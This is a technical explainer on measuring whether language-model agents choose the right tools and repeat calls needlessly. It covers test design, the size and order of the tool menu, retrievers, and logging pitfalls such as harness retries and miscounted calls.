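# Measuring tool selection and repeated tool calls in language-model agents that run multi-plugin software

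## Tools, plugins, traces and agent loops

Tool calling, or function calling, lets a language model operate other software. The model itself only produces text, so developers connect it to a database, a search engine or an image editor by giving it written descriptions of that software's functions and then running whichever function its output names. An agent is a language model together with the software that runs its calls.

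Even when every function works properly, an agent's model may call the wrong function for the job, or it may make calls that repeat earlier ones or add nothing. Either error can raise the cost of a run or spoil its result. If the result is unaffected, people will notice the error only by looking at the calls themselves. To measure these errors, a tester records each call the agent makes and compares the record with what the request needed.

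### How a tool call works

A *tool* is a single function that the model can call. It has a name, a text description and a list of arguments. The *harness* is the surrounding software that prompts the model, executes its calls, returns the results and logs the run. The *tool menu* is the set of tool descriptions that the harness gives the model when it chooses a tool.

Microsoft's *Function calling with chat completion* describes how the harness and the model interact in Semantic Kernel, an open-source toolkit for building agents. The harness lists every available function and its parameters in JSON, a text format for structured data, and sends the list to the model with the conversation so far. The model returns either an ordinary message, which goes to the user and ends the exchange, or one or more function calls. For each call, the harness extracts the function's name and arguments, runs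 the function and appends the result to the conversation. It then sends the updated conversation to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model returns an ordinary message or the harness reaches a maximum number of rounds.

A *tool call* is one request by the model to run a named tool with given arguments. In Microsoft's sample, a user orders a medium pizza with cheese and pepperoni, and the model returns the name `OrderPizzaPlugin-add_pizza_to_cart`, an identifier for the call, and values for size and toppings. The pizza is not added to the cart until the harness runs the tool.

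The *trace* is the ordered log of one run, including every call, its arguments and its result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. A travel-booking agent may say in its last message that it booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

### How software packages its tools

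A *plugin* is a package that supplies one or more related tools. Microsoft's *What is a Plugin?* describes a Lights plugin for Semantic Kernel with functions such as `get_lights`, which lists the lamps and their current state, and `change_state`, which switches a lamp on or off. The developer marks the functions that the model may use, and the model isn't offered unmarked helper functions. Semantic Kernel puts the plugin's name in front of each function's name, so two plugins can both offer a `search` function without a clash. Agent Framework, Microsoft's successor to Semantic Kernel, works with tools in the same general way.

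The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside programs. It packages tools in servers, which are separate programs that may run on the user's machine or elsewhere. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes this sequence. The application sends each server a `tools/list` request and gets back the name, description and argument format of every tool on it. The application then combines these lists into one list for the model. When the model picks a tool, the application sends a `tools/call` request to the server that provides it and adds the result to the conversation.

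Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the protocol's current specification, a tool's name need only be unique within its own server, and an application that merges several servers should tell duplicates apart, for example with a prefix. Testers also need that prefix, because a trace that records only `search` cannot show which plugin the model chose. Under the specification, the application should also pass some error messages, such as one about a wrongly formatted date, to the model so that it can correct the call.

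Software often has to remember something between calls, such as which image is open. The version of MCP released in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026) has no sessions, so each request stands alone. A server that needs memory returns an identifier, which the model passes back as an argument in later calls. Other software keeps track of the current item out of the model's view. In *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents*, Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues (2026) used tools of this second kind to test six models on questions about batches of ultrasonic welds. The model first loads a weld, and every later reading describes the weld it loaded last. OpenAI's older gpt-4.1 often loaded eight welds in a row before reading any, so the readings that followed all described the eighth. It answered correctly in 25 of 60 attempts, and in all 60 when the researchers allowed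 only one call per response.

The same model produced both scores. Anthropic says that a test of an agent tests the model and the harness together. A report of tool-calling errors therefore has to describe both.

### When the model sees the results

Agents differ in when the model receives the results of its calls. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the main design choice behind most agent software. Here, *q* is the user's request, *a*₁, *a*₂, … are the calls, and *o*₁, *o*₂, … are their results.

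- A *looping agent* sees the result of each step before choosing the next. It picks call *a*ₜ on the basis of *q* and all the calls and results up to *o*ₜ₋₁, and it goes on until it answers or reaches a limit.
- A *single-shot agent* issues all its calls in one model response, on the basis of *q* alone, and never sees their results before choosing.
- A *full-plan agent with replanning* also plans all its calls from *q* alone. If call *k* fails, the harness asks the model for a new plan and supplies the calls and results up to *o*ₖ.

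An agent that plans ahead needs a way to refer to results that do not exist yet. Otani and colleagues let the model write `$0` for the output of the first step, `$1` for the output of the second, and so on. The plan can then pass a result from one tool to the next, but the model still cannot read the result and use it to make a decision. With Microsoft's Lights plugin, for example, a model asked to turn on the lamp calls `get_lights`, finds in the result that the table lamp has the number 1, and calls `change_state` for lamp 1. A single-shot agent would have to guess the number when it wrote the plan.

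One model with one set of plugins can work in any of these ways, because the harness controls the timing. Semantic Kernel normally runs each call and returns its result automatically. Microsoft's *Function Invocation Modes* also describes a manual mode, in which Semantic Kernel passes the model's chosen calls to the developer's code. The agent is looping if that code sends the results back for another round, and single-shot if it runs the calls and stops. A looping agent may still issue several calls in one step, as gpt-4.1 did with the welds.

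Looping agents need a stopping rule. The *call cap* is the maximum number of calls the harness allows in one run. Ajenifujah and colleagues set it at 60, and Otani and colleagues set it at 30. When an agent plans its calls can also affect how often it repeats them. With Google's Gemini-3-Flash on one set of multi-part questions, Otani and colleagues found at least one repeated call in 45.5% of tasks for the looping agent and in 5.9% for the full-plan agent with replanning.

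### An invented example

Suppose that a program for analysing microscope scans has four plugins, which together offer twelve tools.

| Plugin | Tools |
|---|---|
| Files | `load_image`, `list_scans`, `export_table` |
| Filters | `denoise`, `sharpen`, `adjust_contrast` |
| Measurement | `count_objects`, `measure_area`, `measure_intensity` |
| Display | `crop`, `rotate`, `draw_outlines` |

*Agentic-J* (2026) presents a comparable agent for Fiji, a microscopy program that many biologists extend with plugins. Its model works from file metadata and never receives the raw images. In *Agentic Large Language Models for Training-Free Neuro-Radiological Image Analysis*, Erdur et al. (2026) built an agent for brain scans. They chose small, separate tools, such as one that only loads an image, partly because these test the agent's planning harder than a tool that bundles several operations. Tool size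 also determines how much there is to measure. If the invented program had a single tool that cleaned a scan, counted its cells and saved the table, the model would have only one choice to get right.

A user asks the agent to remove noise from scan 7, count its cells and export a table. The *reference calls* are the calls that the test's author accepts as a correct way to carry out a request. Here they are `load_image`, `denoise`, `count_objects` and `export_table`, in that order. A looping agent misreads "count" as a question about cell size and produces the following trace.

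| Step | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `load_image(scan=7)` | image A |
| 2 | `denoise(image=A)` | image B |
| 3 | `measure_area(image=B)` | the area of each cell |
| 4 | `measure_area(image=B)` | the same areas |
| 5 | `count_objects(image=B)` | table C, with the number of cells |
| 6 | `export_table(table=C, file="scan7.csv")` | file saved |
| 7 | `export_table(table=C, file="scan7.csv")` | same file saved again |

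### Why selection and repetition need separate scores

At step 3 the model chose the wrong tool, but it had not made that call before. At step 7 it chose a tool the request needed, but the work was already done. Step 4 has both faults, a wrong tool and a repeated call. A tester who checked for only one of these faults would miss the error at either step 3 or step 7.

*Selection accuracy* is the share of tool choices that match the reference. Testers must always state whether they counted single calls or whole requests, since the two can give different figures for the same traces.

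An *exact repeat* is a call with the same tool and the same normalised arguments as an earlier call in the same run. Normalising arguments removes differences that carry no meaning, such as the order of the arguments. Steps 4 and 7 are exact repeats. A *near-duplicate* is a call to the same tool as an earlier call, with closely similar arguments and sometimes a closely similar result. Step 4 would have been a near-duplicate if it had asked for the areas again with a slightly different minimum cell size. A *removable call* is one that a tester could delete, or merge into another call, without losing anything the task needed. Step 3 is removable even though it doesn't repeat an earlier call.

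An exact repeat may be necessary. The pizza plugin in Microsoft's sample has a function that looks up a pizza in the cart, and its description includes an instruction to call it again because the cart may have changed since the last message. With the welding tools, a model that classifies one weld, loads the next and classifies that one makes two identical-looking classification calls about different welds. The invented program avoids this by naming the image in every call.

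A single score can miss unneeded or repeated tool calls. *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026) uses a selection score that checks only whether each expected tool name appears at least once in the run. The invented trace contains all four reference names, so it would get full marks despite the call to `measure_area` and both repeats. The paper uses this score only to supplement answer grading, and it may be enough for that purpose. *LAMMI-Pathology* (2026), a study of agents that analyse tissue images, reports two scores. Its selection score compares the set of tools used with the set expected, so the unneeded `measure_area` call would lower it, but a second `export_table` call would not change it because a set holds each name once. Its redundancy score detects pairs of similar calls to the same tool, regardless of whether the request needed that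 tool.

The two errors can also need different fixes. If the agent calls `measure_area` instead of `count_objects`, a developer might rewrite the descriptions of both tools. That would not prevent the second export, which might have happened because the first one returned an unclear confirmation.

### What a correct table hides

The file that the user opens after step 7 contains the right number of cells. It does not include the unneeded areas, and the second export replaced it with an identical copy. A test that grades only the outcome would give this run the same full marks as a run that made only the four reference calls.

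*AgriGym* (2026), a benchmark for agents that give farming advice, provides a rough estimate of how often the quality of an agent's answer differs from that of its process. Of 8,188 runs, 13.84% had an adequate answer and an inadequate process, and 4.26% had the reverse. These shares depend on the researchers' cut-offs, which were a score of 3 for the answer and 4 for the process. Ajenifujah and colleagues found a more extreme case in OpenAI's o4-mini. Across a set of reworded questions, it made 87 calls in which it passed invented sensor readings to a tool that takes no arguments. Its score on the full set, 69 correct answers in 81 attempts, does not reveal these faulty calls.

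Even a call that looks sensible in the trace may have contributed nothing. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) compared agents that work with images and text against a version without tools, on the same questions. Many tool calls only confirmed answers the agents could have reached without them, and answers that needed correcting often stayed wrong after the call.

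## Choosing the test requests, the correct calls and the tools shown

Each record in a test set holds a user's request, the calls that count as correct and the tools shown to the model. All three affect the score, so a fair comparison of two agents uses the same records for both.

### Six kinds of request

Some requests in a test set should need no tool call. The table gives an example of each kind of request for the invented image-analysis program.

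| Kind of request | Example | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| One tool | "Which scans do I have?" | Call `list_scans` |
| Several dependent tools | "Remove the noise from scan 7, count its cells and export a table." | Make the four reference calls in order |
| Several independent tools | "Give me the area and the brightness of each cell in image B." | Call `measure_area` and `measure_intensity`, in either order or together |
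| No tool | "What does denoising do?" | Answer directly |
| Missing tool | "Stitch scans 7 and 8 into one picture." | Tell the user that no tool can do this |
| Clarifying question | "Crop image B." | Ask which part to keep |

A model that always calls a tool could do well on the first three kinds but would fail the other three. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, tested 57 models on requests that needed one tool, several tools, no tool or a clarifying question. OpenAI's GPT-4o handled 78% of the requests that needed no tool, 60% of those that needed one, 42% of those that needed several and 39% of those that needed a clarifying question. When models should have asked a question, they often called a function instead.

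The easiest way to write a missing-tool request is to take an ordinary request and remove its tool from the menu, but another tool may still be able to answer it. For example, if `count_objects` is removed from the invented program's menu, an agent asked how many cells scan 7 contains can call `measure_area` and count the areas.

Nakamura (2026), in *4 tools, no CSV*, describes a way to check, without a model, whether the tools shown can produce the result a user wants. The tester lists every tool's inputs and outputs and starts with the information in the request. A short program then simulates running each tool whose inputs are available, adds its outputs to the available information, and repeats this until there is nothing new to add. If the result never appears, the tools shown can't produce it. Nakamura's example was a report download that took four tools, and removing any one of them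 made the download impossible. The same check can confirm that the other requests in a test set are possible. It depends on accurate lists, though, and a tool listed as returning a file identifier may return none because the file isn't ready yet.

### Tidy requests and realistic ones

Requests that testers invent tend to be complete and to arrive one at a time. Yu and colleagues started from the logs of real users, who put several small jobs into one message, left out details they had given earlier, and moved between tasks, follow-up questions and chat. For the invented program, a tester might write "Remove the noise from scan 8 and count its cells." A real user who has just worked on scan 7 might write "now the same for 8, is it more than last time?" The agent has to work out what "the same" means, and it should take the earlier count from the conversation without calling a tool again.

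The WildToolBench benchmark contains 256 dialogues of four tasks each. Language models generated first drafts by simulating both the user and the assistant, and people then checked every tool call. No model completed all four tasks in more than 15% of the dialogues.

That figure sounds worse than it is, because the best model, Gemini-2.0-Thinking, got 61% of single tasks right, and four independent tasks at that rate would all succeed only 14% of the time. The scores for single tasks are more informative. The same model completed 78% of first tasks but only 50% of fourth tasks, which depend more on what came before. No model exceeded 50% on requests that relied on information from much earlier in the dialogue. The leading models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may score higher, but a new test set can still use the same categories.

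Accuracy also fell as users switched more often between kinds of request, by up to 30 points in some cases. Yu and colleagues give two reasons: dialogues with many switches contain harder requests, and models tend to repeat their previous behaviour, so a model that has just called a tool is more likely to call one again. A tester can separate these explanations by placing the same request after different kinds of turn.

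### Writing the reference calls

A tester can draft the reference calls by carrying out the request once and recording the calls. The draft needs checking because a successful run may include calls that the request did not require. Zhou, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection*, found this problem in ToolBench, a large collection of requests and web services. Its reference tools came from recorded solutions, and some had no basis in the user's request. The researchers kept a tool if its documentation shared a meaningful word with the request, or if a language model judged that the request described the tool's function in other words.

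This filter suits requests with independent parts, the kind Zhou and colleagues assumed. It is risky for dependent calls, because a tool that looks up an internal identifier may share no words with the request and still be necessary.

If two tools do the same job, the record of correct calls should accept both. Such overlap can appear when software combines several plugins. In *TRACER*, a study of how to choose the tools on a menu, Kher, DK and colleagues (2026) merged several sets of tools from an existing benchmark into a menu of 128. They used a language model to look for substitutes in all 731 turns. It found a single correct tool in 702 of them, so a second tool might also have been right in the other 29.

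Calls that don't depend on each other can come in any order, so the record only needs to list the required calls. If some calls depend on others, the tester can draw a *dependency graph*, in which an arrow from one call to another means that the second needs the first one's result. Any order is correct if each call comes after the calls it depends on.

Suppose the user with scan 7 also wants to know how bright the cells are. After `load_image` and `denoise`, the agent must call `count_objects` before `export_table`, but it can call `measure_intensity` before, between or after them. That gives three valid orders if the agent makes one call at a time. An agent that can make two calls in one step can also pair `measure_intensity` with either of the other calls, and these two routes take the fewest steps.

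WildToolBench automatically checks tasks that can be completed by more than one sequence of calls. People label the dependencies between calls, and a program lists every valid sequence, including those with simultaneous calls. As the agent works, the program compares each call with the sequences that are still possible, so it can report whether the agent followed a valid sequence and whether that sequence was among the shortest.

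Scoring against one recorded order is simpler, but it marks correct work as wrong, as Kher and colleagues acknowledge about their own accuracy score. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 496 runs from four well-known tool-calling benchmarks. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them (18.5%). The causes included wrong reference answers, graders that accepted only one route, and mistakes by language models acting as graders, so faulty reference calls account for only part of the 18.5%. The review took about 11 minutes of expert time per task, which is practical for a test set of a few hundred records.

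Arguments need rules too. Some must have a fixed value, such as the number of the scan. Others must be the result of a particular earlier call, and a few, such as a file name that the user didn't specify, can be almost anything. Each accepted tool needs its own rules, because equivalent tools may take the same information in different forms. In Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, one version of a tool for proposing code changes takes a project's owner and name as two arguments, and another takes them as one.

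### A test record

Here is a complete record for the request about scan 7.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Request | "Remove the noise from scan 7, count its cells and export a table." |
| Kind | Several dependent tools |
| Starting state | Scan 7 exists, no image is open, and there are no exported files |
| Tool menu | All twelve tools, in a recorded random order |
| Required calls | `load_image`, `denoise`, `count_objects`, `export_table` |
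| Dependencies | Each call needs the result of the one before it |
| Accepted alternatives | None; `measure_area` does not produce the table of counts |
| Optional call | `list_scans`, once, before `load_image` |
| Argument rules | `scan` must be 7; each `image` or `table` must be the result of the preceding required call; `file` may be any name that ends in ".csv" |
| Expected result | One exported table with the correct number of cells |

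The optional call is included because an agent may first check whether scan 7 exists. The test's author could reasonably forbid that call, but should decide before seeing any results. The tester can find the correct number of cells by running the four required calls without a model.

The rule about images catches an error that a list of tool names would miss. An agent could call all four tools in the right order but pass `count_objects` the original image A instead of the cleaned image B.

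### The number of tools on the menu

A tester measures the effect of the tool menu by keeping the request and its reference calls fixed and changing only the tools shown. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) did this in *ToolBottleneckBench* with invented office tasks, such as deciding whether to escalate an overdue case. They tested 21 configurations, each a model with particular harness settings, on menus of 8 and 128 tools. Every menu included the necessary tools. The added tools closely resembled them but never returned any records.

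The larger menu lowered the success rate by 12.3 percentage points. In those runs, the harness removed the extra tools as soon as the model called a correct tool. When the extra tools stayed throughout, the success rate fell by 17.5 points.

Most of the 12.3-point loss came from a limit on response length, not from choosing the wrong tool. The harness limited each response to 1,024 tokens, or fragments of text, and for some models this included their reasoning. With 128 tools to consider, these models often ran out of tokens before naming one. The harness cut off 411 runs with the large menu, 391 of them before the first call. In the six configurations with the most cut-offs, raising the limit to 16,384 tokens reduced the loss from 43.7 points to 2.7. At least one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, was an exception. It lost 18.1 points even though the harness cut off only 0.7% of its runs.

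*ToolMenuBench* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) reports a larger effect. Seven models completed 32.1% of tasks when shown every tool on menus of 25, 100 and 250 tools, and 85.7% when a filter showed only the tools needed next, about one on average. This is weak evidence about selection, since a model that sees one tool has almost nothing to choose. The filter also relied on hand-written statements of what each tool needs and produces. A short menu was not enough by itself. When the filter instead showed the five tools whose text best matched the request, the models completed only 22.1% of tasks, probably because the list often left out the tool needed next.

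Agents with large tool libraries usually depend on a *retriever*, a program that searches the library and shows the agent a short list of tools. A longer list is more likely to contain the right tool, but it also contains more wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues found that success rose as the list grew to 20 tools and did not improve further at 30. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026), which deals with scientific calculations, found that expanding the library itself from 100 to 500 tools sometimes lowered accuracy, partly because similar tools pushed the right one off the list.

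Scores from tests that show the agent different numbers of tools are not directly comparable, because a random guess is more likely to be right with 8 tools than with 128. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) proposes a correction for chance.

### Tools that overlap

A tester who enlarges a menu must also decide what to add. Babu and Iyer distinguish six kinds of distracting tool, and a multi-plugin program could contain all of them:

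- tools that sound relevant but don't help, such as `sharpen` when the user wants less noise
- near-duplicates, such as a second plugin's `reduce_noise` with different requirements
- wrong tools that accept the same arguments, as `measure_area` and `count_objects` both accept an image
- tools that are useful only later, such as `export_table` before there is a table
- risky tools, such as one that deletes scans
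- tools from an unrelated field, such as a calendar.

Their paper breaks down the results by kind only for the best filter, so it doesn't show which kind causes the most errors on a full menu.

In a study of near-duplicate tools, Li and colleagues found 169 tools named `send_email` among 367,174 MCP tools, with 78 different sets of arguments. They also had five models choose between two, three or five tools that could all carry out the request but differed in one respect, such as the description or the arguments. When there were two tools and one had its `to` argument renamed `recipient_id`, models chose that tool only 1% to 10% of the time. When the argument was renamed `receiver` instead, they chose it 35% to 51% of the time. Models probably chose the `recipient_id` version less often because the name suggests an internal identifier, and the user had supplied an email address.

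To separate the effect of such wording from the effect of a tool's position on the menu, the researchers used a conditional logit model. It gives the probability that a language model picks the tool in position *i*:

P(*i*) = exp(*βx*ᵢ + *γ*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*βx*ⱼ + *γ*ⱼ)

Here *x*ᵢ is 1 if the tool has the more common wording (or, for descriptions, the fuller wording) and 0 otherwise. The number *β* measures the effect of the wording, and *γ*ᵢ the effect of being in position *i*. The median size of *β* was 3.82 for changes to the arguments and 1.48 for changes to the server's name. Between two tools with equal position effects, these values mean odds of about 46 to 1 and about 4 to 1, respectively.

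Every tool could do the job, so these preferences count as errors only if the record lists just one tool as correct. When Li and colleagues asked for an email to be copied to a second person, which only one tool allowed, all five models chose that tool.

### The specificity trap

Tools often overlap when a general tool covers part of what a narrower one does. This overlap can lead the model to choose the general tool when the narrower one is correct, an error Kher and colleagues call the "specificity trap".

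One customer-service test for a shop and a telephone company has 128 tools, many of them deliberately easy to confuse. At each step, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose a tool. The harness recorded the choice but continued the run with the correct call, so that one mistake could not cause another. At 315 steps, the correct call was one of five narrow tools for managing orders. When all 128 tools were shown, GPT-5.4 instead chose the general tool `get_order_details` at 36.4% of these steps.

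TRACER, the researchers' retriever, reduced this to 16.4%. It stores the call sequences from past successful runs and, at each step, finds the tools that followed the current sequence in those runs. It ranks these tools by how often they followed the sequence and by how closely the current conversation resembles the earlier ones, then shows the model only the top five. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 chose each narrow tool correctly.

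| Correct tool | With TRACER's five tools | With all 128 tools | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| `add_gift_message` | 77% | 32% | 79 |
| `file_shipping_insurance_claim` | 69% | 49% | 79 |
| `schedule_installation` | 58% | 29% | 57 |
| `split_order_shipment` | 51% | 14% | 54 |
| `request_return_pickup` | 38% | 16% | 46 |

Part of the improvement is automatic, because a model cannot choose a general tool that TRACER has left off its list of tools. The 36.4% figure may also overstate the problem. Looking up an order before changing it is often sensible, but the test counted it as wrong because the recorded run had gone straight to the narrow tool. However, under the shop's instructions, the model did not need to check an order's status first.

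Across all steps in this test, TRACER raised GPT-5.4's per-call selection accuracy from 57.2% to 61.9%, but it did not help the model finish more tasks. When GPT-5.4 continued from its own calls, it succeeded 58.3% of the time with TRACER's best-performing list length and 58.2% with the full menu.

Testers can choose requests for which a narrow tool is correct, include a plausible general tool among the tools shown, and report how often the model picks the general one. If the general tool could be a useful first step, the record for that request should list it as optional.

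### The order of the tools

The order in which tools are listed can decide which one a model chooses when nothing else distinguishes them. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) presented models with two identical listings. For two of the models, labelled nano and mini, the first tool's share of choices was 72 percentage points higher than the second's. But in one set of trials, where the description praised a tool that was too limited for the request, nano strongly favoured whichever tool came second.

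Order seems to matter much less when the tools do different things. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) tested a list of 15 tools in five orders. Among models trained to follow instructions, those with at least four billion parameters stayed near 100% accuracy at almost every position. These models showed no consistent preference for the beginning or end of the list. This is compatible with *Advertising to Agents*, which also found the largest effects where the listings gave the model no other basis for a choice.

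A tester can balance the order of the tools by rotating it. *BiasBusters* (2025) ran each request five times with five interchangeable tools, moving the first tool to the end each time, so that every tool appeared once in every position. Rotating the invented program's twelve tools would take twelve runs per request. Rotation keeps most tools next to the same neighbours, so a tester who suspects that neighbouring tools affect each other should use random orders.

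### Menus for tasks with several steps

When a task requires tool calls that depend on each other, the tools shown to the agent must include every one it needs. Retrievers that rank tools by their similarity to the request often miss some. If a user asks for an emailed receipt, the tool that sends the email is easy to find. It may be harder to find the tools that look up the order, create the receipt and find the customer's address, which the agent needs before it can send the email.

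Yan, Lin and Wang (2026), in *The Menu Is an Execution Prior*, built a retriever for this problem and tested it on 304 ToolBench tasks. It selects 32 tools based on how many of a tool's inputs the request already supplies, how many of one tool's inputs another tool can produce, and which tools usually came first in past successful runs. It then places tools that produce information ahead of those that need it. The agent used Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, and could make at most 8 calls.

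| Menu of 32 tools | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| ToolBench's own selection and order | 73.7% |
| ToolBench's selection in the new order | 77.3% |
| New selection and new order | 89.8% |

The new order alone added 3.6 points, and the new selection added another 12.5. Nakamura's report example suggests why a missing tool does more harm than a bad order. With all four tools present, a program that returned to blocked steps found the route in all 24 possible orders, while a program that went through the list once found it in only one.

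Yan and colleagues also found that the share of menus containing every tool in the reference solution rose from 51.0% to 70.4%. But the agent completed 89.8% of the tasks, so at least 59 of its 273 successes used menus that lacked part of the reference solution. Either those tasks had other valid solutions or the grader counted some failed attempts as successes.

There is some evidence that the original benchmark's grader, GPT-3.5-turbo, was generous. On 50 harder tasks, it gave the new menu 70% and its best competitor 54%. The newer GPT-5.5 gave the same runs 34% and 30%. The new menu still came first, but its lead fell from 16 points to 4.

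### Was the tool missing, or did the model ignore it?

When an agent with a retriever fails to call the right tool, there are two obvious explanations. The retriever may have left the tool off the menu, or the model may have seen it and chosen another. The harness can tell these apart if it saves the menu at every step. The overall score is then a product:

share of requests with the right choice = share with the right tool on the menu × share of those in which the model chose it

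Suppose the retriever includes the right tool in the list shown to the model for 80 of 100 requests, and the model chooses it for 60. The overall score is 60%, the retriever's score is 80%, and the model's score is 60 out of 80, or 75%. With this retriever, the overall score could not exceed 80% even with a perfect model.

The retriever can cause a large share of the failures. Xu and colleagues had two retrievers each choose 16 tools from a library of 2,048. One matched words in the request and included all the required tools only 19.4% of the time. The other first picked the right service and then ranked its tools, and it included all the required tools 77.8% of the time.

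A third possibility is that the model made no choice. In the same study, an automatic grader labelled 849 failures as selection errors. None of those runs contained a call, and in 838 of them the harness had cut off the model's response. A tester should count such runs separately.

The model's score of 75% in the example also depends on the retriever, which may have found the right tool mainly for the easier requests. A tester comparing two models should therefore show both the same tools for each request. A tester can also change one part of the system and run the same requests again. Zhou and colleagues replaced their trained model's choice with a simple rule that always took the retriever's first suggestion, and success fell by about 13%. When they kept the model and replaced the retriever with one designed for ToolBench, success rose.

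The most direct test is to add the missing tool to the list and check whether the model then chooses it. Kher and colleagues made a similar comparison at steps where TRACER found no matching sequence in its records and ranked tools by their descriptions instead. Showing the model all the tools at those steps would have raised selection accuracy by 38 points on average, so the short list caused much of the loss.

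In a task with several steps, the tester should look for the earliest missing tool. Nakamura's incomplete menu included the tool that downloads the report but not the one that looks up the project. The download failed, and no change to the download tool or the model's instructions would have fixed it.

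## Logging the calls and repeating the runs

Once the test records are ready, the harness runs the agent on each request and logs what happens. The table shows a full log entry for step 7 of the invented trace, where the agent exported the same table a second time.

| Field | Entry for step 7 |
|---|---|
| Request | `scan7-count` |
| Run | 3 of 10 |
| Call | `scan7-count/run3/call7` |
| Tool menu | Version 2, order 5 |
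| Tool | `export_table`, from the Files plugin |
| Raw arguments | `{"file": "scan7.csv", "table": "C"}` |
| Normalised arguments | `file=scan7.csv, table=C` |
| Result | Same file saved again |
| Error status | None |
| Start and end | 14:02:31.4 to 14:02:31.9 |
| Started by | Model |
| Attempts | 1 |

The normalised arguments show the repeat even if the model wrote them in a different order at step 6. The log should also keep the raw arguments, because a normalisation rule can be wrong. For example, a rule that converts everything to lower case would merge `Scan7.csv` and `scan7.csv`, even on a computer that treats them as different files.

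Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, already records most of these fields. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event*, it also records when it has shortened a tool's result. This record helps explain some repeats, since a model may call a tool again if it never received the end of the first result.

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes a call's arguments and result optional because they may contain sensitive information. Without the arguments, two exports of one table look the same as exports of two different tables. If privacy rules forbid storing the arguments, a tester could store a hash, which is a short code computed from their normalised text. Matching hashes reveal exact repeats but not near-duplicates.

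Settings that stay fixed during a run, such as the model version and the limit on response length, can go in one log entry per run. The harness should record the values it actually used. Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, found that seven of their own files listed a response limit of 2,048 tokens when the real limit had been 1,024. Their program had saved a general setting that one of its functions ignored.

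### Calls that the harness misses

A harness finds tool calls by parsing the model's output, and it can miss calls in a format it doesn't expect. Wang and Sang tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 115 customer-service tasks. They first used the parser that the serving software's documentation lists for the Qwen2.5 family. The harness recorded no calls, although 789 of the model's messages contained text that looked like a call. With a parser and prompt template made for this model, the harness ran 636 calls. On a simpler function-calling test, the same change raised the model's score from 0.00 to 0.96.

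The harness should save the raw output, because a tester with only the first log would wrongly conclude that the model never tried to use a tool.

A harness can also recognise a call but not run it. In one of Wang and Sang's training runs, 40 responses contained more than one call, and the harness ran only the first call in each and dropped the other 68. Separate counts of the calls the model wrote, the calls the harness recognised and the calls it ran would reveal both unrecognised and dropped calls.

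### Retries by the harness

Suppose `export_table` saves the file but a slow network delays its confirmation too long. The harness treats the call as failed and sends it again, so the file system shows two exports even though the model made only one call. Foojay's *Your Agent's Tool Calls Will Run Twice* (2026) describes this sequence as a common fault in working agents. The fault is in the harness or the tool, so the second export should not count as a model repeat.

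If the harness instead reports the timeout to the model, and the model requests the export again, the model has made two calls. The second counts toward the model's total whether or not it was reasonable.

Retries can happen at several levels, often out of the tester's view:

- AWS's *Retries* describes a software kit in which every client automatically re-sends requests that fail for temporary reasons.
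- Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, re-sends a request to an overloaded model up to five times.
- Under the July version of MCP, a tool that needs more information returns a request for it. As Zuplo, which makes software for managing APIs, explains, the application then sends the original call again with the answers, under a new identifier.

A tester who counts requests arriving at the MCP server would therefore see two calls where the model made one. It is safer to count calls in the model's output and list every attempt under the call that caused it. Some toolkits make this easy. Cloudflare's retry function, for example, passes the attempt number to the code it runs, so that code can log it.

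Foojay recommends giving each call a key made from the step, the tool, a hash of the arguments and an identifier for that run of the step. All retries of a call carry the same key, so the tool can return the saved result instead of repeating the work. The run identifier gives a new call with the same arguments a different key. Without it, the tool would treat the new call as a retry and not carry it out.

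### Caches, repeat blockers and call caps

Some harnesses save each tool's results and return the saved copy when the model repeats a call. The tool runs once, but the model has made two calls. Other harnesses refuse exact repeats and send the model an error message. The log should include refused calls, because the model chose them. A refusal also changes what the model sees next, so a repeat rate measured in a harness that refuses repeats doesn't predict the rate in one that allows them.

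Logging software may remove repeated events. WhyOps, a logging service, can discard events whose content matches an earlier event, but it exempts tool calls because a repeated call may be legitimate. A service that discarded duplicates without this exemption would delete the repeated calls a tester wants to count.

UK AISI's *Caching* explains that Inspect keeps a separate cache of model responses for each repeated run by default. If a tester turns this separation off, all ten runs can reuse the same saved response, which makes the agent look perfectly consistent. The guide also recommends using a model's dated name, since a general name such as `gpt-5.5` may later refer to a newer version.

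A cap on calls limits how many repeats a tester can observe. If an agent makes ten useful calls and then repeats the last one until the harness stops it, it makes 20 repeats with a cap of 30 calls and 50 with a cap of 60. The log should record which limit ended the run, and testers should give agents the same cap when comparing their repeats.

### A misleading name and reused identifiers

verl is an open-source library for training language models by trial and error. One of its measurements has the name `timing_s/agent_loop/tool_calls`, which looks like a number of tool calls. Wang and Sang found that it is the number of seconds spent on them, and that version 0.9.0 of the library reports no count at all.

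They added their own counter, but first put it in the function that runs a program's tests. The training software also used that function to grade the model's final answers, so the counter included grading runs as well as the agent's calls. They then moved it to the code that handles only the agent's calls. A tester can catch both mistakes by running a few requests, counting the calls by hand and comparing that count with the counter's total.

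The other problem is that call identifiers can repeat within a trace. *IdeaTrail* (Guo, 2026) provides 1,170 generated traces of agents that develop research ideas. Many responses in these traces contain several calls, and each result carries the identifier of the call it answers. The identifiers are unique only within one response. In 723 traces, at least one identifier appears again later, and one appears 36 times.

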